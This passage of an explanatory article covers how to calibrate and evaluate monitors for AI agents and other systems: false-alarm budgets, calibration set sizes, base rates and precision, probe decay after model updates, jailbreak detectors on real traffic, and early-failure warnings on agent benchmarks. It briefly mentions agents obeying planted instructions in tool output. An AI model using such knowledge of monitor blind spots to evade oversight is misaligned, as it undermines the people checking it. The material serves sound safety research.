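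Under the stricter rule, the operator chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and sets the lowest threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate stays within the budget. The rate will then be within budget for at least 95% of possible calibration sets. However, the threshold is higher, so the monitor catches fewer failures, and the rule typically needs more calibration data.

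Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, and both kept false alarms within their stated limits. As expected, the average rule caught more of the incorrect solutions. Neither rule can make up for a weak score. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors based on a separate model that checks each step of a solution caught more than 90% of the incorrect ones, compared with about half for monitors based on the model's own token probabilities.

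### How many healthy cases are enough?

The 38% in the last example shrinks as the calibration set grows. To certify a false-alarm rate r with 95% confidence, we need enough healthy units, m, that a monitor with a true rate of r or more would be unlikely to stay silent on all of them:

(1 − r)^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

For a 5% rate, this gives a minimum of 59 units, none of which may raise an alarm. Allowing one alarm in the calibration data raises the minimum to 93.

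| Budget | Healthy units for a guarantee on average | For 95% confidence, no calibration alarms | For 95% confidence, one calibration alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The units have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten units, and 3,000 tokens from one response don't count as 3,000.

Meeting the minimum makes it possible to set a threshold, but the monitor may still catch nothing. Measuring its detection rate requires failures, which are usually harder to collect. If a monitor catches 18 of 24 failures, its detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 55% to 88%. With four times as many failures at the same detection rate, the interval would still run from 65% to 83%. The monitor for emergent misalignment described earlier raised an alarm in time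 in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, which gives an interval of 64% to 93%.

### Gao's audit

Gao applied the stricter rule, at 95% confidence, to four prediction problems:

- whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation;
- whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything;
- whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, using a benchmark called AgentDojo;
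- whether an agent that works in a web browser will fail its task, using a benchmark called ST-WebAgentBench.

For each problem, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible information, a probe on the activations, and a combination of the two. The target, fixed in advance, was to catch at least 80% of the positive cases at both a 5% and a 10% budget. The table gives the results for the combined monitor.

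| Problem | Healthy calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms / detection | 10% budget: false alarms / detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20% / 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

No monitor met the target, but the reasons differ.

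Gao had too few healthy units on ST-WebAgentBench for the procedure to set an alarm threshold. It needs at least 29 for a 10% false-alarm budget and 59 for a 5% budget, but Gao had 23. Without a threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao rightly doesn't report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

A shortage of data may also have limited the monitor for high-stakes messages. With 69 healthy calibration messages and a 5% false-alarm budget, the threshold had to be the highest calibration score, and only 0.7% of healthy test messages exceeded it. A lower threshold might have caught more than 64% of high-stakes messages and stayed within the budget, but 69 messages weren't enough to certify one.

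For refusals, the main problem was that the probe's scores didn't separate them well from healthy requests. Healthy requests were plentiful, but many of the requests the model went on to refuse scored no higher than the top few percent of healthy ones. When Gao dropped the safety margin and used a plain 5% threshold, the probe's detection rate rose only from 72% to 75%, so more calibration data could not have closed the rest of the gap.

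Gao then retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). A team that chose between these two probes by AUROC would therefore have picked the worse one for that budget. The retraining method isn't proven, though, because Gao had seen the test results before trying it, and a similar attempt at the 5% budget cut detection to 57%.

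On AgentDojo, the probe's false-alarm rate on the test tasks exceeded the upper limit estimated from the calibration tasks. At the 10% budget, the probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 healthy calibration scores, which put that limit at 8.9%. The probe raised an alarm in 14 of the 75 test cases with a harmless attempt, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%. The two sets used different user tasks, which may be enough to explain the gap.

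Separation was also poor on AgentDojo. The probe described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, averaged activations over the whole request. Those two results contrast partly because Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts and the detection rate over groups of ten. Gao's main AgentDojo probe, which read the last token instead, had an AUROC of 0.80 over groups and caught two of the 38. With only 38 cases, catching none is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9%.

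False-alarm rates also differed between kinds of task, which the overall rates don't show. At the 5% budget, the monitor that used only visible information had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on AgentDojo, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. A user who worked only in Slack would have had nearly three times the false-alarm rate that the budget allowed.

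Activations can still be useful to a monitor. At the 5% budget, adding them to the visible information raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages and 11 for refusals, though it didn't help on AgentDojo. We can't infer from the audit how often monitors fail in general, because it is one author's work, the four problems are not a random sample, and both agent tests used the same 7-billion-parameter model.

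### When the traffic changes

Both guarantees from Schirmer and colleagues assume that future cases resemble the calibration data. Engineers often calibrate on tidy public instruction datasets, but real users write differently.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on harmless prompts from real users. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They first set the detectors' thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection. On the real users' prompts, one detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts, raised false alarms on 12% to 27%, depending on the language model it monitored. A plain linear probe on Llama 2 raised them on 20%.

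The mismatch also inflates the detection rate. On Llama 2, the first detector caught an average of 97% of jailbreaks at the threshold set on curated prompts, but it also flagged 24% of harmless prompts from real users. When Tehabsim and colleagues set new thresholds on real prompts, false alarms came closer to the budget, but the detectors missed many attacks of some types, in some cases despite a high AUROC.

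A monitor that raises no false alarms in calibration can still raise many on new tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity monitor whose threshold, for each of two models, flagged none of 192 legitimate replies in calibration. If the replies were independent, that would put the false-alarm rate below 1.6%. On new legitimate tasks, the same rule flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. It also caught only 1 of the first model's 19 failures, compared with 11 under a looser threshold. The new tasks differed in both their wording and the format of their source material, so the two effects can't be separated.

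A monitor's threshold can stop working in a new setting even if the monitor still ranks cases fairly well. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a simple probe for rule-breaking and unsafe text and tested it on datasets not used to build it. Its mean AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.85 when they built it from the same kind of data. But when they also carried over a threshold meant to catch 95% of violations, false alarms rose to between 77% and 94%. In cases like this, an operator can keep the probe and set a new threshold.

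Setting a new threshold won't always make a monitor accurate enough. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports on five probes with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests. The original thresholds transferred poorly to 70 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless requests, flagging between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Even thresholds set on the matched pairs left error rates of 23% to 33%, because the probes' scores didn't cleanly separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

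When failures are rare, operators can spot a badly fitting threshold without labelling anything, because almost every unit is healthy and the overall alarm rate is close to the false-alarm rate. If a monitor with a 5% false-alarm budget flags 24% of a day's requests, either the threshold no longer fits or real failures have suddenly increased. A reviewer can find out which by reading a small sample of the flagged requests.

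### When the model changes

A probe reads one model's activations, and companies keep changing their models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested what happens to an unchanged probe after its model is updated. Duan trained probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Some were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and the others were forms of fine-tuning, or further training.

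After quantisation, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of the combinations of probe and update that Duan tested. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of combinations, and in about one in seven it ended below 0.70, the level Duan had defined in advance as unusable. The probes for personal information degraded most, perhaps partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove such information. Across all updates, the median drop in detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate was 14 percentage points for those probes, 9 for harmful requests, and 2 for requests the model ought to refuse.

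These losses probably understate the problem for an operator who keeps the old threshold. Detection at a 5% false-alarm rate normally means that the evaluator has reset the threshold to give 5% on the updated model. If the operator doesn't reset it, the false-alarm rate could also move away from 5%, and Duan doesn't report by how much.

The information that the probes need mostly survives fine-tuning but moves to a different direction in the activations. Probes retrained on the updated model typically recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In a separate test of 216 combinations, this repaired all 111 that were damaged, though by a lenient standard. Duan counted a probe as repaired if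 it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

The evidence covers only two fairly small models, but checking a probe after every round of fine-tuning is a small burden compared with running one that has stopped working. The repair restores the probe's ability to rank cases, but the operator still has to set the threshold. To certify a 5% false-alarm rate again, the operator would need at least 59 new healthy units from the updated model.

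## What does an alarm mean when failures are rare?

A monitor can stay well below its false-alarm limit and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that trigger an alarm, and when failures are rare, nearly every case is healthy, so even a low rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones. Anyone deciding whether to act on an alarm needs to know the monitor's precision, the share of alarms that come from real failures. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of cases in actual use that fail.

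Call the base rate π, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Out of all cases, a share πd fail and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − π)f are healthy and raise one anyway. Therefore

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The monitor in the earlier confusion matrix had a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows what it would do in 100,000 runs at three base rates.

| Base rate | Failing runs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
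|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but at a base rate of 0.1% its operator has to investigate about 62 false alarms for each real one. The alarms are still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of failure from 0.1% to 1.6%, and silence lowers it to 0.02%.

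For half of the alarms to be real at that base rate, πd must equal (1 − π)f, so f must be 0.001 × 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.08%. That is about a sixtieth of the monitor's actual rate. Catching more failures would hardly help, because even perfect detection would raise precision only to 2.0% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. Confirming a rate as low as 0.08% with 95% confidence takes at least 3,740 healthy runs without a single alarm.

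### Axelsson's argument about intruders

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge what a positive test means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins, and credited the idea to earlier work by Matthews.

Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of at most about 2%.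 These figures are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values.

The base rate depends on the unit. The same office's base rate is 100% when counted per day instead of per event. The base rate and the false-alarm rate therefore have to use the same alarm unit, or the formula's result is meaningless.

The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examines how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more log records without a matching increase in attacks.

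### Correcting results from a balanced test

Researchers often test a monitor on roughly equal numbers of failing and healthy cases, which inflates its precision. Weighting each case by its group's share of cases in use, divided by that group's share in the test, corrects this. Suppose the test has 100 failing and 100 healthy runs, and 1% of runs fail in use. Each failing run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each healthy run gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 80 true alarms count as 1.6 and the 5 false alarms as 9.9, so the precision is 1.6/11.5, or 13.9%, as in the table.

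Reweighting also shows that a small test gives only a rough estimate of precision when failures are rare. With 5 false alarms in 100 healthy runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 2% to 11%. In the balanced test, that puts precision between 88% and 97%. At a base rate of 1%, precision could be between 7% and 27%, even if we know the detection rate exactly.

Reweighting changes only the proportions of failures and healthy cases, so it can't correct for differences between the healthy cases in the test and those in use. If 1% of prompts were attacks, reweighting Tehabsim and colleagues' results for their jailbreak detector on curated prompts would predict a precision of 16%. Using the detector's false-alarm rate on real users' prompts instead would give a precision of 4%.

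Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, is even less useful when failures are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. The monitor that catches 80% of failures is only 95% accurate, because of its false alarms.

### Precision–recall curves

The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is easy to compare between datasets, but it doesn't show how much rare failures reduce precision. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08% moves a monitor along about one twentieth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. At a base rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80%, that change raises precision from 1.6% to 50%.

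A precision–recall curve shows this by plotting precision against the detection rate (recall) at every threshold. An operator can use it to see what fraction of alarms will be real if the monitor has to catch, say, 80% of failures. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average precision over all detection rates.

The area under the precision-recall curve can be interpreted only with the base rate. A monitor with random scores raises alarms on failing and healthy cases equally often, so its precision equals the base rate at every threshold, and so does its area, on average. An area of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing when half the cases fail, but excellent when one in a thousand does. To apply a curve from a balanced test to actual use, an engineer needs to recompute precision at each threshold from the detection rate, the false-alarm rate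 and the real base rate.

### What "58% more likely" means

Reporting only a relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, can also make a result sound stronger than it is. In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, Pendyala scored each response in a conversation on five yes-or-no criteria and computed an "instability" score from the recent failures. The preprint reports that the near-term probability of failure was up to 58% higher when a conversation entered an unstable phase.

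If the probability of failure starts at 1%, a relative increase of 58% raises it to 1.58%. We would then expect 100 failures in 10,000 stable turns of conversation and 158 in 10,000 unstable turns. If an operator treated every unstable turn as an alarm, more than 98% of the alarms would be false.

Failures were much more common in the preprint's own data, where 588 of 1,994 turns (29.5%) failed. Pendyala predicted whether at least one failure would occur in the next five turns. If turns failed independently at that rate, 83% of five-turn stretches would contain a failure. Failures probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but they were clearly routine in the conversations studied. It is unknown whether the same ratio would hold where 1% of turns fail.

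The 58% is also the largest of eleven results from different settings of the score, and the other ten ranged from 11% to 50%. The 58% figure compares the most unstable quarter of turns with the most stable quarter, omitting the middle half, so it overstates the increase over an average turn. It comes from 542 turns in only 22 conversations. The score didn't predict hallucinations in any of the settings.

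Pendyala replaced this analysis later the same month. The new version, *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, drops the 58% figure and uses a larger dataset, in which 46% of turns are failures. It also gives the absolute risk of a failure within the next three turns, which was 89% after the highest-risk state and 38% after the lowest. The difference is large, but failures are again common in this setting.

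The new version reports a precision–recall area of 0.912, compared with an average of 0.518 when the labels were shuffled. It also reports that a failure followed within three turns in 89% of cases where the risk state had just risen and 70% where it had not, so the overall base rate for those turns must lie between 70% and 89%. If the area was calculated on the same turns, random scores should give an area of at least 0.70, and the improvement over chance is much smaller than the comparison with 0.518 suggests.

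A monitor can have a very high relative risk and still raise mostly false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a relative risk of 75 (a run with an alarm is 75 times as likely to fail as a run without one), but more than 98% of its alarms are false.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Epic's sepsis model, which Kamran and colleagues tested for its reliance on doctors' suspicions, is also an example of low precision in practice. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%.

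At the same alert threshold as in Kamran and colleagues' study, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It detected 843 sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709. Its precision was 12%, so doctors would have to evaluate about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Many of the patients whose sepsis it detected were already getting treatment. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

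The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. He argued that this definition of sepsis isn't the one that matters to patients, though he didn't call Epic's analysis wrong.

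In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, with each system's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
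| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The new model is better than the old one, which had a precision of 7% to 14% at the same detection rate. But four out of five alerts at MetroHealth were false, even though the AUROC there was 0.92. Oregon had a lower AUROC and three times as many false alarms per healthy patient, but its precision was higher because sepsis was more common there. At Oregon's base rate, MetroHealth's error rates would give a precision of about 51%.

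But a high false-alarm rate can lower precision more than a low base rate does. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the updated model at three hospitals near Boston, where staff did not see its scores. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet precision was lower in the older group (14% against 23%). The false-alarm rate was 32% in the older patients and 0.8% in the younger ones, which outweighed the older group's higher base rate.

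Precision also depends on what counts as one prediction. Precision over all patients was 14.5% when Tuttle and colleagues judged each hospital stay by its highest score. It was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Hospitals often silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce interruptions. In this study, an eight-hour silence lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

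### When low precision is acceptable

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth checking. Suppose a check costs c and an undetected failure costs m. If the probability of failure after an alarm is p, ignoring the alarm costs p × m on average, and checking it costs c. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

p > c / m.

If a check costs $5 and a missed failure costs $1,000, an alarm is worth checking when the probability p that it signals a real failure exceeds 0.5%. A precision of 1.6% is well above that threshold. In the 100,000 runs with a base rate of 0.1%, checking all 5,075 alarms would cost about $25,000 and prevent $80,000 of damage. Checking every run would cost $500,000 and prevent $100,000 of damage. Checking the alarms would lose money only if each check cost more than about $16.

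The same costs determine where to set the threshold. What matters here is the cases just below the current threshold, which are usually less likely to be failures than the average alarm. Lowering the threshold slightly raises the detection rate by Δd and the false-alarm rate by Δf. The damage prevented is mπΔd, and the extra checks cost c(πΔd + (1 − π)Δf), so the change pays off when

Δd / Δf > (1 − π)c / (π(m − c)).

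With the costs above and a base rate of 0.1%, the right-hand side is about 5. The engineer should keep lowering the threshold as long as each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate raises the detection rate by more than five points.

If an alarm stops the run automatically, a false alarm wastes work worth w. If stopping a failing run prevents all the damage, m, then acting on the alarm is worthwhile when pm > (1 − p)w, or p > w / (w + m), where p is the probability that the alarm is correct. Alarms therefore need to be much more precise when they discard hours of good work than when they only prompt a quick check.

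By this reasoning, a precision of 12% could be acceptable for sepsis, since examining about eight patients to find one case is a small burden compared with leaving that case untreated. But the original model also missed two thirds of the cases, and the ease of checking its alarms doesn't make up for that.

The calculation assumes that a check always finds the failure in time to prevent it. If checks succeed only half the time, p has to be twice as high. Success may also depend on precision, because a reviewer who has dismissed 60 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without looking properly. Axelsson worried about this effect, which a cost per check doesn't capture. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies that specify how long to wait before responding.

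### Adding a second review

Another remedy is to have a slower, more careful reviewer check each alarm before anyone acts on it. The reviewer could be a person or a second language model. Wong and colleagues suggest something similar for the updated sepsis model, where bedside nurses would sort real alerts from false ones.

Suppose the second stage confirms 90% of real failures and wrongly confirms 5% of healthy runs, and we apply it to the 5,075 alarms from 100,000 runs with a failure rate of 0.1%. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it confirms 72 of the 80 true alarms and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones. This raises precision from 1.6% to 22%.

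The two stages are unlikely to make independent errors, though. Any healthy run that reaches the second stage has already triggered the first, and it may trigger the second for the same reason. If the second stage wrongly confirms half of these healthy runs, precision barely improves.

| | Failing runs | Healthy runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms from the first monitor | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
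| Confirmed, independent errors | 72 | 250 | 22% |
| Confirmed, half of the false alarms shared | 72 | 2,498 | 2.8% |

If the second stage makes the same mistakes as the first, it confirms every false alarm and precision doesn't rise. A second probe on the same activations is therefore a poor choice. A better second stage uses information that the first monitor lacked, such as a nurse's examination of the patient or a program's check of what an agent's script would delete.

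An engineer should measure the second stage's error rates on alarms from the first monitor, because its false-alarm rate on ordinary healthy runs could be much lower. For half of the confirmed alarms to be real in this example, the second stage must wrongly confirm at most 1.4% of the false alarms it receives. It also can't recover the 20 failures that the first monitor missed, and it misses another 8, so the detection rate falls from 80% to 72%. The second stage also takes time to run, which shortens the lead time.

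## Do monitors warn before an agent's task fails?

An agent can make a task impossible to complete many steps before the run ends, and the log may not show when this happened. In one benchmark task, set in a simulated shop, a customer wants both a return and an exchange, but would prefer the exchange if only one is possible. If the agent processes the return first, the order's status changes and the shop's system then rejects the exchange. The benchmark records only that the task failed, not which step caused the failure.

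Some agent failures have a clear onset, such as the unsafe tool call in Gao's AgentDojo test. For ordinary task failures, researchers could try to date the onset by checking when the agent breaks a written rule. Huang and colleagues, who built PrefixGuard, wrote five such rules for the shop, including one that lets an agent change an order only if the order's status allows it. Agents broke at least one rule in 19 of 94 failed runs, so the rules could date the onset in at most about a fifth of failures. Agents also broke at least one rule in 21 of 265 successful runs, so breaking a rule doesn't always lead to failure.

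### Learning from final outcomes alone

Without marked onsets, researchers have to train a monitor on the final verdicts. PrefixGuard does this by giving every step of a recorded run its own label:

label(t) = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0.

T is the number of steps in the run, t is the current step and H is the warning horizon. In a failed run of 20 steps with a horizon of 3, steps 17 to 20 get the label 1. Steps 1 to 16 get the label 0, like every step of a successful run, even if the agent made its fatal mistake at step 5. With an unlimited horizon, all 20 steps get the label 1, including the four before the mistake.

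With either horizon, the monitor learns to predict failure rather than to recognise the mistake. A short horizon trains it to predict whether the run will soon end in failure, which depends partly on when the agent gives up or reaches a step limit. An unlimited horizon trains it to estimate the risk of failure at any point, and much of that risk may be predictable from the task alone at step 1.

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (tasks on websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (mixed tasks) and TerminalBench (command-line work). They trained a separate monitor for each benchmark and horizon. They took the highest score from each successful calibration run and set the threshold to allow alarms in 10% of those runs, so alarms are counted per task. In the test, an alarm counted only if it came before the run's last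 step.

Lead here is the share of the run's steps that remain after the alarm. An alarm at step 13 of a 20-step run has a lead of 7/20, or 0.35, and a missed failure counts as zero. The table gives results for a three-step horizon, then for an unlimited horizon.

| Benchmark | Average steps per run | False alarms | Failed runs caught | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9 | 7.4% / 9.1% | 51% / 66% | 0.04 / 0.40 |
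| τ²-Bench | 16 | 12.3% / 10.8% | 99.7% / 88% | 0.17 / 0.55 |
| SkillsBench | 32 | 9.0% / 10.1% | 74% / 70% | 0.06 / 0.56 |
| TerminalBench | 37 | 9.5% / 10.9% | 96% / 88% | 0.22 / 0.62 |

PrefixGuard caught from 56% of failed runs on WebArena to 93% on τ²-Bench, averaged over all the horizons tested. Its average lead ranged from 0.15 on WebArena to 0.39 on TerminalBench, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for four older methods of monitoring logs and business processes. If failed runs are about as long as other runs, a lead of 0.15 is between one and two steps on WebArena, and a lead of 0.39 is about 14 steps on TerminalBench.

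False-alarm rates stayed fairly close to the 10% budget. On τ²-Bench they exceeded it for all 18 trained monitors, with averages of 10.8% to 13.1% depending on the horizon. But all 18 shared one split of the successful runs, with 718 for calibration and 718 for testing, so an unlucky split could explain the whole excess. Failures were common in these benchmarks, from about a third of runs on τ²-Bench to more than three quarters on WebArena. If only 1% of runs failed, about 8% of the runs flagged by the τ²-Bench monitor with an unlimited horizon would be failures.

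### Longer horizons, longer leads

Lengthening the horizon increased the lead on every benchmark. On τ²-Bench, the average lead rose from 0.17 with a horizon of 3 steps to 0.38 with 15 steps and 0.55 with no limit. The share of failures caught fell from 99.7% at 3 steps to 86% at 15, and was 88% with no limit. WebArena was the exception to this tradeoff, because the monitor with no limit gave longer leads there and also caught more failures.

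A monitor with a high detection rate can still give very little warning. One of the older methods measures how unusual a run's tool calls are compared with those in successful runs. It flagged every failed run on three of the benchmarks, with false alarms in 7% to 10% of successful runs. But its average lead was only 0.04 to 0.08, or one to two steps before the end.

When lead is measured from the end of the run, an alarm can have a long lead even if it came after the mistake that caused the failure. The lead also grows the longer the agent continues after the alarm. If the 20-step run in the example had lasted 40 steps, the same alarm at step 13 would have had a lead of 0.68 instead of 0.35.

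PrefixGuard's longest lead times may come from recognising tasks or agents that usually fail. No run appeared in both the training and test data, but every task in the test data also appeared in training. Tasks had an average of about 5 runs each on WebArena and 270 on TerminalBench. The runs came from 39 language models, some presumably much weaker than others. A monitor that identified the task and the model from the first few steps could predict the outcome fairly well before anything went wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance on new tasks or agents.

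One comparison in the PrefixGuard paper is consistent with this explanation. It used a simpler network trained on the average of the text features from all the steps so far, which discards the order of events. This network ranked partial runs at least as well as PrefixGuard in 15 of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. PrefixGuard did better mainly at short horizons on WebArena and SkillsBench. For longer warnings, the words in the run seem to have mattered more than their order. Those words could include error messages as well as signs of a hard task, so the comparison doesn't show which the monitor used.

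### When the evidence appears

An alarm near the start of a run must depend on something other than visible signs of trouble if the first such sign usually comes late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to read failed runs in full and rate every turn from 1 to 5 for relevance to the failure. The runs came from two agent benchmarks and three collections of conversations, such as customer support chats.

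Only 5% to 11% of turns had an average rating of 4 or more. In failed runs, the first such turn came, on average, 63% of the way through on AppWorld, where agents use software tools, and 69% on ALFWorld, where they act in a simulated home described in text. In the conversations, it came 59% to 84% of the way through. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern, and their correlations with the models' ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.74.

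By comparison, PrefixGuard's alarms with an unlimited horizon came early. For the failures it caught, the average alarm came between 20% and 39% of the way through the run, based on dividing the average lead by the share of failures caught. The benchmarks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if evidence appears as late in PrefixGuard's benchmarks as in AppWorld, many of its alarms came before a careful reader would have seen anything wrong. Those alarms could be real forecasts, although the repeated tasks make it more likely that the monitor recognized a risky task or agent. The raters may also have missed subtle early mistakes, and Baidya and colleagues warn that the ratings don't show which turns caused the failures.

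Their monitor also learns only from final outcomes, but it tries to work out which turns matter. One network gives turn k a risk score s_k, and another gives it a weight π_k, with the weights adding up to 1. Training adjusts both so that the weighted sum

r = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + π_T s_T

predicts whether the whole run failed. This encourages the networks to put weight on the turns that best distinguish failures from successes, although nobody has labelled those turns. The weights depend on the complete run, so a further network learns to estimate them from the turns so far. The monitor combines this evidence with a simpler predictor, which learns to guess the final outcome from every partial run.

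The simpler predictor raised alarms earlier than the evidence signal but was less accurate. Combining the two with the same kind of threshold rule raised the best accuracy from 70% to 81% on customer support. On the two agent benchmarks, the gain was only about two percentage points, from 75% to 77% on AppWorld and from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld.

Baidya and colleagues traced the trade-off between accuracy and the share of the run that had passed when the alarm came, without setting a false-alarm budget. Accuracy counts false alarms and misses equally. They averaged the share of the run that had passed over every run with an alarm, so an early false alarm makes a monitor look faster. As a check, they compared timing against the share of failures caught, and their full system kept its advantage.

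They also compared the full system with leading language models that read the unfinished run and estimated its chance of failure. A language model was almost as accurate on AppWorld (78.5% against 78.8%) and more accurate on ALFWorld (96.6% against 94.3%). But the trained monitor had the better overall trade-off between accuracy and timing, and was more than 1,000 times cheaper per decision than GPT-5.2.

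### Stopping runs that look doomed

An operator who only wants to save computing costs needs to know early that a run will fail, but not when it went wrong. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained linear probes to predict failure from an agent's activations. After each of the first six rounds, a probe scores the activations at the last token of the agent's action, and a high score stops the run.

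They tested this on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, using three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each model 800 times in each environment. They tested each probe on tasks excluded from its training data, which rules out the simplest way of memorising which tasks fail.

Some probes became useful much sooner than others. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it was 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third. With Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, the probe was close to chance until after the second round.

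Ruan and colleagues limit the harm by setting a minimum recall, which they define as the share of eventually successful runs that survive every check, not the share of failures detected. A minimum recall of 90% means that the monitor stops at most 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, so it limits the false-alarm rate to 10% per task.

The budget must cover up to six checks. Checking earlier can save more computation, but checking later provides better information. The researchers tried 46,656 ways of dividing the budget among rounds and chose the one that saved the most tokens on validation data while keeping recall two percentage points above the target. The table shows the tokens saved on test data, compared with the best policy that checks only once.

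| Environment and model | One check, 10% budget | Up to six checks, 10% budget | Up to six checks, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
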